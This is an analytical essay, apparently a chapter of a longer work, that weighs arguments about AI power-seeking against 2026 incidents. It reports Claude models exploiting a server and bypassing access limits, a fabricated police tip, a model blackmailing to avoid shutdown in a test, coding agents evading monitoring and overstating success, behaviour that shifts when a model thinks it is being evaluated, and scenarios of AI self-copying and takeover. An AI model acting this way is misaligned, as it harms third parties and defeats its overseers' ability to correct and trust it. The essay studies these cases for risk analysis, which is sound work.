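On 30 November, less than two weeks after the release, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

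If unsafe products didn't sell, companies would have less need for an agreement, because each would hold back out of self-interest. The proposal makes more sense in Carlsmith's model, where a company that holds back alone may lose business to one that doesn't. An agreement would reduce what a company gains by rushing and what it loses by waiting. But the proposal is weak evidence about OpenAI's reasons, since a leading company might also welcome limits that slow its rivals.

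The companies would need a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and a better model would have a lower one.

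Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, whom Carlsmith thanks for input on his 2021 project, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The laboratories in Carlsmith's story could agree to limit how well their chimps guess the next word in a book and still teach them military strategy.

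Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made o3 more inclined to please its graders. If this is true of models generally, a badly chosen limit could make C3 more likely, leaving models harder to trust even if they are less capable in one respect.

If a well-chosen limit permanently kept AI from becoming much more intelligent than humans, N1 would be false and Ngo's argument would fail at its first premise. C1 could still be true, because its threshold is lower. The limit might lower the probabilities of C3 and C4 by making companies less tempted to release systems before understanding them, but only among the companies that had agreed to it.

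## Claude's unintended actions on real websites: warning shots

Developers have more reason to accept limits on AI if they have seen it misbehave. About seven weeks before OpenAI proposed its limits, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers events during tests and the company's own use of the models. Carlsmith expected people to get warnings from the behavior of comparatively weak AI systems, but few of these events look like attempts to gain power.

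### What the models did

Anthropic sorts the actions into four categories. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

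Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several of the cases. Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it, so it found a flaw in the university's server and exploited it to run commands on the server. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

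In the best-known case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip went to spam instead of reaching the police, who later found it in the site's records.

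### How Anthropic found out and what it changed

Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic began the review in July with its cybersecurity tests and later widened it to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It first looked for incidents as severe as some it had disclosed on 30 July and 9 September, found no more, and then searched for milder ones.

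Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives their criticism as much prominence as the tip itself. Rijo notes that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how common the behaviour was. The review was still going on.

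Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It built new tools that, in tests, blocked every case in the report. It also took some public evaluations offline, began moving its internal agents to better-contained infrastructure, and started modifying its training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

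Most of these measures limit what Claude can reach without changing its objectives. By Carlsmith's definitions, they can still make a system practically PS-aligned, but only while the limits stay in place. Anthropic acknowledged that alignment training alone is not sufficient, at least in the short term.

### Whether these were warning shots

Carlsmith uses "warning shots" for cases where people see and correct misaligned power-seeking in systems that are relatively weak but strategically aware. His examples of worrying behaviour include lying to humans, breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorised access to resources.

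The false tip probably doesn't qualify as power-seeking. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If so, the tip is more like the employee's bad presentation in Carlsmith's comparison than the employee's theft, and it gained Claude no power. The incident is still serious because, as the police objected, an AI had presented invented information as though it came from a person who knew something about a murder.

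The university server is a better candidate. Carlsmith counts it as power-seeking when a grid AI hacks into other computers to work out how to supply town A, and Claude likewise took control it hadn't been given to finish its task. The unpaid database query is a milder example. In both cases it is unclear whether the model was strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense. It may have tried whatever would get it past the obstacle without considering what else the access would let it do.

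The more severe incidents raise the same doubt. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises and never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. But the behaviour wasn't simply a mistake about whether the target was real. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

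An older case fits Carlsmith's definition more closely. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where it read emails suggesting that it would be shut down. In one run it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail and similar misconduct occurred in up to 96% of the test scenarios. The model was trying to keep power that people wanted to take away, and it did so in a contained environment where researchers had set out to provoke it. Carlsmith expected many warning shots to happen this way.

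The server and database cases are therefore minor warning shots at most, and the false tip isn't one. Yet the tip made the headlines, presumably because it involved a murder and a police force, so public attention may be a poor guide to which incidents reveal most about future danger.

### Where the evidence enters each argument

In Carlsmith's argument, warning shots can make both C4 and C5 less likely, depending on how soon people respond. Even if a warning doesn't prevent the damage in C4, it can make C5 less likely if people gain better monitoring tools or practice in shutting systems down.

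A warning shot also affects C3, and in the opposite direction. Carlsmith calls this kind of behaviour important evidence about how well current techniques align AI systems, so each new case should make a reader somewhat more pessimistic about how hard alignment is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident leads her to raise C3 from 40% to 50%, but the response to it leads her to lower C4 from 65% to 50%. The probability of both, given C1 and C2, hardly changes:

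0.40 × 0.65 = 26% before, and 0.50 × 0.50 = 25% after.

Whether a warning shot is good news overall depends on how much people do about it.

C4 concerns deployed systems, whereas Anthropic's cases come from tests and internal use, though a model that sends a tip to a real police force already has some real-world influence. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. It found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severe cases of overstating success in about another 2%. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. This is well short of the damage in C4, but it shows that such failures also happen outside artificial tests.

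Ngo doesn't use the term "warning shot" and has no separate premise for early failures. Misaligned behaviour in weak systems is some evidence for N3, but he discusses it under N4, where it bears on two of his four factors, transparency and coordination. If people can tell that an AI is planning treachery, they can shut it down before it acts, and knowing about the plan would also help them coordinate. Ngo thinks people will agree much more easily on how to deal with superintelligence if less capable systems do things that would clearly be catastrophic coming from a more capable agent.

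This standard differs from Carlsmith's because it depends on how obvious the danger is to the people who have to agree. The university server incident meets it only in part. A far more capable AI that took over any computer that kept it from finishing a task could do enormous harm, but people have to infer this, and a sceptic can reply that the real incident did almost no harm.

### Garfinkel's case for optimism

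Ben Garfinkel, whose objection to older arguments for AI risk is covered under N2, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, some sign of it should appear well before things are out of hand. He thought people would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing in horrible and confusing ways, and would have time to work on solutions.

By his own account, there were no examples at that time. The events of 2025 and 2026 support his prediction that signs would come before a catastrophe. It is less clear that progress has been gradual enough. Only eight months passed between an AI's first success on The Last Ones, the small and weakly defended test network, and the report that two models had beaten the much harder Zero Energy. Carlsmith prefers early warning shots because weaker systems are easier to control and researchers and governments need time to respond.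 Their time to respond runs from the first warnings until very powerful systems arrive, which may be long before 2070.

Carlsmith thinks Garfinkel's view is too optimistic even if progress is gradual, for three reasons. The first is that recognising a problem doesn't solve it. A fix may change a model's observed behaviour without changing its underlying objective. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and the training may even teach it which lies those are.

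*Anthropic finds answer*, from heise, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail tests, and Anthropic attributes the improvement to better safety training. Haiku 4.5 is also the model that sent the false tip. The tip shows that a perfect score on one test reveals little about behaviour elsewhere, but the two failures are too different for it to show that the fix was superficial. Anthropic has since described contained tests in which AI models went against a user's instructions in other ways, for example to protect another model or to steer a human coworker.

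Carlsmith also replies that more capable systems may produce fewer visible failures whether or not they are better aligned, because they can better predict which attempts to gain power people will detect. Developers might then conclude that they had solved the problem, or that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence. In a footnote, he adds that the understanding an AI needs to see the benefits of power may be closely related to the understanding it needs to avoid being caught. If an AI develops both at nearly the same time, the period of clumsy, obvious attempts could be very short or might never occur.

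Ngo makes nearly the same point. He suggests that an AI may not realise that treachery is possible until it also realises that treachery would not yet work. It would then have no reason to make a failed attempt that people could learn from. This point is stronger in his argument than in Carlsmith's, because the agents in N2 have large-scale goals and can wait to pursue them. An APS system's only goal may be to finish today's task, in which case it gains nothing by waiting. Such a system is more likely to produce a warning, but that warning is weaker evidence about how a patient system would behave.

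The current evidence on this reply is mixed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, the model apparently treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changes as a result, so readers can't tell whether the tests make it look safer or less safe than it is.

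In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the less expected result. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. For these models, tests may therefore exaggerate misbehaviour of the kind Anthropic reported. That counts against applying Carlsmith's reply to present systems, though the reply is mainly about more capable ones. A model whose behaviour depends on what it thinks a test is for could also come to adjust its behaviour to hide something.

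Carlsmith's last reply is that some people will go ahead even when everyone knows about the problem, because they think the risk is smaller or are willing to take it. He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse in 2021. He admits that harm from AI may be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause. Ngo also mentions global warming, but thinks AI may be harder to coordinate on, since it is hard to infer future danger from how present systems behave.

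The companies' response in 2026 falls between what Garfinkel hoped for and what Carlsmith feared. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training and slowed some releases by the start of September, but neither was stopping. Garfinkel was right that developers wouldn't ignore such failures. But his argument also requires them to do enough, and pausing some training is weak evidence of that.

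### What would change the estimates

For every premise except N1 and C6, the table lists observations that should raise or lower a reader's probability, assuming the earlier premises are true. Misbehaviour by present models is hardly evidence about whether people will build superintelligence (N1) or how bad it would be to lose power permanently (C6).

| Premise | Would raise it | Would lower it |
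|---|---|---|
| C1 | A model takes extra access because it has worked out what it could do with it | Models get past obstacles only by trial and error |
| C2 | Customers keep buying AI agents after serious incidents | Customers switch to AI that only gives advice |
| C3 | Each round of safety training is followed by new kinds of failure | Training against one failure also prevents others |
| C4 | Harmful power-seeking appears in products that had passed their safety tests | Developers repeatedly find and fix it before release |
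| C5 | People fail to stop an AI that they know is seeking power | People quickly stop a capable AI that resists them |
| N2 | A model pursues the same aim across unrelated tasks | Models give up extra access once a task is done |
| N3 | Researchers trace misbehaviour to a stable, unwanted goal | The cause turns out to be vague instructions |
| N4 | Governments and companies can't agree on a response to clear evidence | Researchers can detect an AI's plans before it acts |

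The table leaves out the absence of warnings because such an absence could mean that the models are safe, that they are good at avoiding detection, or that nobody is looking. Neither Anthropic nor the Philadelphia police knew about the false tip between 18 July and 28 September, so those ten weeks looked the same to them as if there had been no tip.

The number of warnings people see depends on two things:

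rate of visible failures = rate of failures × share of failures that people notice.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of its runs and people notice half of these failures, so they see a problem in 5% of runs. Its successor misbehaves in 20% of runs, but people notice only a tenth of the failures, so they see a problem in 2%. The successor looks safer although it misbehaves twice as often. Reported incidents can also rise without models getting worse. Anthropic had so much to disclose in October partly because it had started looking.

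Anyone who cites a lack of warnings as evidence against C3, C4 or N3 therefore needs an independent estimate of what share of failures people notice. Researchers could get one by planting known failures among ordinary transcripts and counting how many the monitors catch. Outsiders would also need to be able to check the result. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification, as Bot Mutiny reports.

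## The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026: correction

Correction, in Carlsmith's sense, requires people to notice an AI's misbehaviour and keep it from gaining or holding on to power. That may mean switching it off when many people already rely on it. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off its two most advanced models, though apparently not because they were seeking power.

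### The order and its reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

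*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides of the dispute that followed. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and the company refused. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code.

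At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls this the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

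The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the government based the decision on its evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors would jailbreak the models.

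The bureau used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it immediately needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

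It is doubtful whether either covers the use of a model over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives only the model's answers, not its source code or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. The bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

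On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### What the withdrawal shows

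The case shows that people can withdraw a deployed AI system worldwide within hours if its developer cooperates. Anthropic cooperated even though it thought the order was wrong. The task was also easy. Rozenshtein notes that the weights of a model offered in this way never leave the company's servers, so Anthropic only had to cut off access, not track down copies.

The case doesn't show that people could stop an AI that resisted, because these models didn't resist. Misalignment may not have been the reason for the order. A jailbreak lets a person misuse a model, and Carlsmith's estimate excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong humans. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but a model could serve one country's interests and still seek power its designers never intended it to have.

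The withdrawal was probably not correction by Carlsmith's definition. It can show that the process for withdrawing models works, but not how people would cope in a real emergency.

Even so, it exposed practical problems. Rozenshtein observes that a ban on access by foreign employees could shut out researchers needed to fix the fault. The government did not exempt Anthropic's foreign staff from the ban for Mythos 5 until 26 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that businesses that had built the models into their software could face interruptions. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and customers could switch to an older model. People might be much slower to switch off a model that had been running their power grid for years.

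### The boundary between C4 and C5

Correction can be easy or nearly impossible. In Carlsmith's easy example, a laboratory notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In his hard example, the AI has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. If people have a probability p of finding each copy, and the searches are independent, their chance of finding all n copies is

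pⁿ.

With p at 99%, the chance is about 37% for 100 copies and 0.004% for 1,000. Real searches wouldn't be independent, since one good detection method might find every copy, but a single copy that escaped could make more.

The trillion dollars of damage in C4 is far short of the permanent loss of power in C5. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and the pandemic did not end human control of the future. However, the systems in C4, unlike a virus, might try to defeat the people fighting them.

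People might also stop the damage without fully regaining control. Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many backup copies that destroying them all would require an extreme measure such as shutting down the internet. People might instead share power with it or confine it to a limited domain. C5 would be false as long as the arrangement lasted. Carlsmith doubts that it would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to expand its power. People living under it might not know for decades whether C5 was true.

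### What could hold a power-seeking AI back

Carlsmith argues that even a very capable AI could face serious limits. Whether it succeeds depends on the strength of the opposition as well as its own abilities. The table summarises most of the constraints he discusses.

| What the AI might need | What could limit it |
|---|---|
| Better abilities | Shortages of computing power and data, and the need for real-world trial and error |
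| Secrecy | Monitoring by governments, banks, laboratories and data centres |
| Access to other computers | The cyber defences of its own time |
| Computing power | Competition for chips, and the time and money it takes to make more |
| Money | Its starting position and its competitors |
| Control of machinery | Factories, vehicles and weapons that still need human operators |
| Human help | The need to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people |
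| New technology | The need for laboratories, workers and experiments |

The AI would also have advantages. Copies of one system might coordinate much better than human groups do. In a war, threats of retaliation might not deter an AI that has no fixed location to strike. But misaligned systems with different goals might interfere with each other.

For Fable 5, the most important constraint would have been computing power. To stay online against Anthropic's wishes, it would have needed to get its weights onto computers that the company didn't control. Cyber defences might not have stopped a more capable model from doing this. Six months later, OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy test network, which suggests that this constraint is weakening, although nobody was defending the network.

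### Feedback loops and nuclear power

Correcting one system can also change how people build and use the next. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and stricter safety standards. A frightening enough failure might even bring about worldwide bans that would otherwise seem impossible.

His main precedent is nuclear technology. High-profile accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power. He also thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than occurred. People have also largely avoided human cloning, in his view mainly for ethical reasons.

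The June withdrawal set off a small feedback loop of this kind. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but kept it private. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only.

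This happened without a disaster, which is encouraging. But most of the new measures are about misuse, so they would do less to stop a model that sought power on its own initiative. Feedback loops can also overshoot. Carlsmith thinks the cuts in nuclear power plausibly did more harm than good, and Anthropic argued that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if it applied to every company. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a trusted process for judging such risks.

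### How correction could fail

Correction takes time, and AI capabilities could grow too quickly to allow for it if AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI. Carlsmith points out that people would then have less experience of failures before the next generation of systems arrived, and that a lead of a few months would be a larger advantage. In June, a dispute about one jailbreak took 18 days to settle, even though both sides wanted to settle it quickly.

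Safe systems may also be too expensive or too limited to compete. An "alignment tax" is the extra cost or lost capability that comes with making a system safe. Anthropic's new classifier had a similar drawback, because it blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Customers may put up with that, but if safe systems were far more expensive or far less capable, cautious developers would fall behind. So would people trying to use aligned AI to defend themselves against misaligned AI.

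Some failures may go unnoticed even after deployment. A misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years because an open attempt to gain power would be too risky, and change course only once other misaligned systems had thrown society into disorder. The Fable case gives some idea of how much testing can miss, even when no AI is trying to hide the flaw. Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, but within three days the government had learned of a bypass.

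Carlsmith cites climate change as a precedent for failed correction and as an example of how people can ignore warning shots. The issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, but it remains unsolved. He attributes this partly to the number of actors involved, some of whom deny the problem, and partly to the incentives of those who cause the harm.

Nuclear power was easier to cut back because a country could close its own reactors without anyone else's agreement. The June withdrawal was similar, since one government could act against one company. Correction would be more like climate policy if developers in many countries had equally dangerous systems. In Anthropic's tests, the models that reproduced Fable's findings included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the Commerce Department's letter did not cover. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that U.S. export controls cannot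 stop the spread of advanced AI.

### A modern human in the Stone Age

Ngo has no separate premise for correction, so N4 covers everything from an early shutdown to a long struggle that humans lose. His example of a modern human in the Stone Age shows why greater intelligence or knowledge might not be enough to take control.

*AGI safety from first principles* attributes part of the time traveller's problem to the way he is "deployed". He can be in only one place at a time, he can't travel or send messages quickly, and an accident could easily kill him. He also has almost no infrastructure to work with, and his neighbours could stop him with a spear.

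An AGI would have fewer of these limitations because it is software. Training it takes much more computing power than running it, so each extra copy would need relatively little. Ngo expects that a misaligned superintelligence with internet access could buy or hack enough hardware to run thousands of copies. These copies would be able to communicate with each other instantly.

Fable 5 was somewhere in between. Unlike a time traveller, it could serve huge numbers of people at once, but Anthropic could still cut off everyone's access. A copy on hardware outside the company's control would have made the model harder to correct but no more intelligent.

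### Ngo's four factors in Carlsmith's argument

Ngo thinks four factors will affect whether humans stay in control. All of them bear on N4, but the corresponding parts of Carlsmith's report bear on several premises.

| Ngo's factor | Closest discussion in Carlsmith | Premises it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI development | Take-off | C5, and C4 through the time available to respond |
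| Transparency of AI systems | Barriers to understanding | C3 |
| Constrained deployment | Controlling circumstances | C3 |
| Political and economic coordination | Competition and corrective feedback loops | C3, C4 and C5 |

By take-off, Ngo means the period in which AGIs go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Carlsmith uses the term for any transition from a lower level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. Ngo thinks progress will eventually accelerate if making an AGI more intelligent by some amount δ allows it to build a successor that is better by more than δ. Suppose the successor's gain is k × δ, and the same happens in each generation. After ten generations the original gain has become

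k¹⁰ × δ.

This is about 58 times the original gain if k is 1.5, but only about a thousandth of it if k is 0.5. Ngo expects a speed-up eventually but isn't sure it will come before AGIs are superintelligent. Carlsmith adds that a fast take-off need not break with earlier trends or leave one developer far ahead.

On transparency, Ngo is encouraged that researchers can read and alter every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. But he warns that their findings may become obsolete as systems change. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of understanding AI systems as a reason alignment is hard. Engineers make planes safe by understanding the physics of each part, whereas a trained AI is still largely a black box. He suspects that even understanding its mechanism well might not be enough to predict an agent that thinks of options no human would.

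Constrained deployment is the clearest example of a safeguard that affects different premises in the two arguments. Carlsmith compares it to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays Bob but doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and the law gives him a reason not to steal. Bob's goals stay the same, and the arrangement works unless he becomes too good at hacking or avoiding detection. An AI under similar restrictions may be practically PS-aligned, so effective restrictions make C3 less likely. In Ngo's argument, the restrictions count against N4 rather than N3, because the AI's goals are still misaligned.

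In Carlsmith's argument, coordination among developers can lower the probability of C3, C4 or C5, depending on when an agreement takes effect. Ngo treats coordination as a reason to doubt N4 whenever it happens, and he expects it to be easier if AI develops slowly.

### The same safeguard in two calculations

A reader might conclude from the June withdrawal that governments will be able to switch off most dangerous systems quickly. She would then lower her probability for N4 in Ngo's argument. In Carlsmith's argument, she would have to consider when the switch-off would happen, and she could easily count its benefit twice.

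Say she starts with Carlsmith's 65% for C4 and 40% for C5, and thinks quick withdrawals would prevent half of the disasters in C4. If she simply halves both numbers, the probability that both premises hold, given the earlier ones, falls from 26% to

0.325 × 0.20 = 6.5%.

But C5 is conditional on C4, so it concerns only the disasters that quick withdrawals failed to prevent. These would tend to be the worst cases, in which the AI had spread to other computers or its developer refused to cooperate. She might reasonably raise C5 to 60%, which gives

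0.325 × 0.60 = 19.5%.

These figures are invented, but they show why an off switch that works on cooperative companies may reduce C4 much more than it reduces the risk of permanently losing control.

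## Companies run by AI: power gained without a seizure, and the catastrophe premise

An off switch helps only while people can manage without the system they want to turn off. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how AIs might come to run so many companies and institutions that people could no longer do without them. The first part describes a slow loss of control ("going out with a whimper"), and the second describes a sudden one ("going out with a bang").

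### The whimper and the bang

The whimper happens because some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but trial and error can't show whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of ways to raise a score. Companies would raise their profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by hiding their failures. Investors might try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers might trick them into thinking they had succeeded.

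For a while people would notice these problems and choose better measures. As society became more complex, that work would require automated trial and error, and human reasoning would have less and less influence. People might never reach a consensus that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a time. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

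The bang involves AIs that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that wants influence has a reason to perform well. Such AIs would start by being useful, for example by earning money for their owners or giving sensible policy advice. Now and then one would fail badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. Eventually people would depend on AIs so heavily that they couldn't recover if many failed at once. The influence-seeking AIs would then have little reason to keep cooperating, and a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could set off the collapse. Afterwards people would share the world with sophisticated AIs that they couldn't get rid of, which is how Christiano distinguishes the bang from an ordinary disaster.

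He adds a bloodless version in which governments and armies automate much of their work, and one day the machines ignore an order from military leaders. The leaders may react at once, but they depend on the same machines to do so.

N4 and C5 describe the end of the bang well, but C4 fits it awkwardly. In Christiano's story, the AIs may do little damage until recovery is impossible, so C4 and C5 could come true almost together. He warns that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Carlsmith gives C5 a probability of 40% because he sees a large gap between C4 and C5. A reader who finds Christiano's story plausible should give C5 a higher probability, since people would have little time to correct the problem between the two.

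### One AI or many

No single AI takes over in Christiano's story. *AGI safety from first principles* contrasts it with scenarios from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in which one AGI gains power through technological breakthroughs, largely apart from the wider economy. Earlier versions feature superhuman nanotechnology, biotechnology or hacking. Ngo thinks it very likely that some future technology would give a decisive advantage to anyone who alone possessed it. He sees the main question as whether AI will develop fast enough to leave one system that far ahead. Christiano expects something closer to a single takeover if progress is fast enough, because AIs would have less time to spread through the economy first.

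Both arguments allow for either outcome. Ngo's premises refer to "AIs" in the plural, and he says that in both kinds of scenario misaligned AIs end up with much more power than humans and aligned AIs. Carlsmith makes the same point with chimpanzees, who are powerless even though no single human or institution rules the world. He would consider the human position tenuous if nearly all the most capable AIs sought power in misaligned ways and AIs drove most scientific and economic growth. He adds that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services, as Christiano's influence-seekers do at first.

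Doubting that one AI could ever get so far ahead is therefore a reason to expect a different kind of takeover, but not a reason to reject either argument. The number of AIs still affects whether a takeover would succeed. Ngo thinks misaligned AIs would have an incentive to cooperate at our expense, and they could build trust in ways that humans can't, such as by sending a possible ally a copy of themselves to inspect. But AIs that had competed with each other during training might be bad at acting as a group.

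### Power that nobody seized

Suppose none of the AIs in these companies wants power. One company lets an AI make its investments because the AI does so better than the managers, and its competitors have to follow. The same happens with hiring, lending and government contracts. After some decades, people still hold the shares and the job titles, but AIs make nearly all the decisions, and each AI does what its owner asked.

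In the third of Ngo's three routes to power, AIs gain power without aiming for it. His example is an AI that trades shares very well without understanding how its trading affects society. Its designers built it to accumulate wealth, but the AI itself doesn't have that goal. Ngo places this route largely outside his report, which is about the intentional behaviour of advanced AIs.

Ngo treats Christiano's two stories differently for the same reason. The bang is one of his main disaster scenarios, but in the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* he classes the whimper as an undesirable structural change, like a shift in the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. He was inclined to give such arguments little credence until people had explored them much more thoroughly.

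Carlsmith limits his argument in nearly the same way, since C4 and C5 both depend on misaligned power-seeking. In a footnote to his total, he excludes catastrophes that come from other forms of misalignment.

| Scenario | Second-species argument | Power-seeking argument |
|---|---|---|
| One AI seizes power with new technology | Covered | Covered |
| AIs in many companies seek influence, then stop cooperating | Covered | Covered, though C4 and C5 may come true together |
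| AIs pursue measurable goals until people can't steer society | Left out as a structural risk | Left out, unless the AIs seek power in unintended ways |
| People hand decisions to AIs that do as their owners ask | Largely left out | Left out |

The line is hard to apply. Christiano sees no clean division between an AI whose measurable target no longer matches what people want and an AI that has stopped pursuing the target. An AI that runs a company for profit might, for example, lobby against a law that would limit its authority. Carlsmith would count this as misaligned power-seeking if the AI's designers never intended it and it results from a problem with the AI's objectives, but not if they wanted the lobbying. The effect on the rest of society could be the same in both cases.

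### Gradual disempowerment

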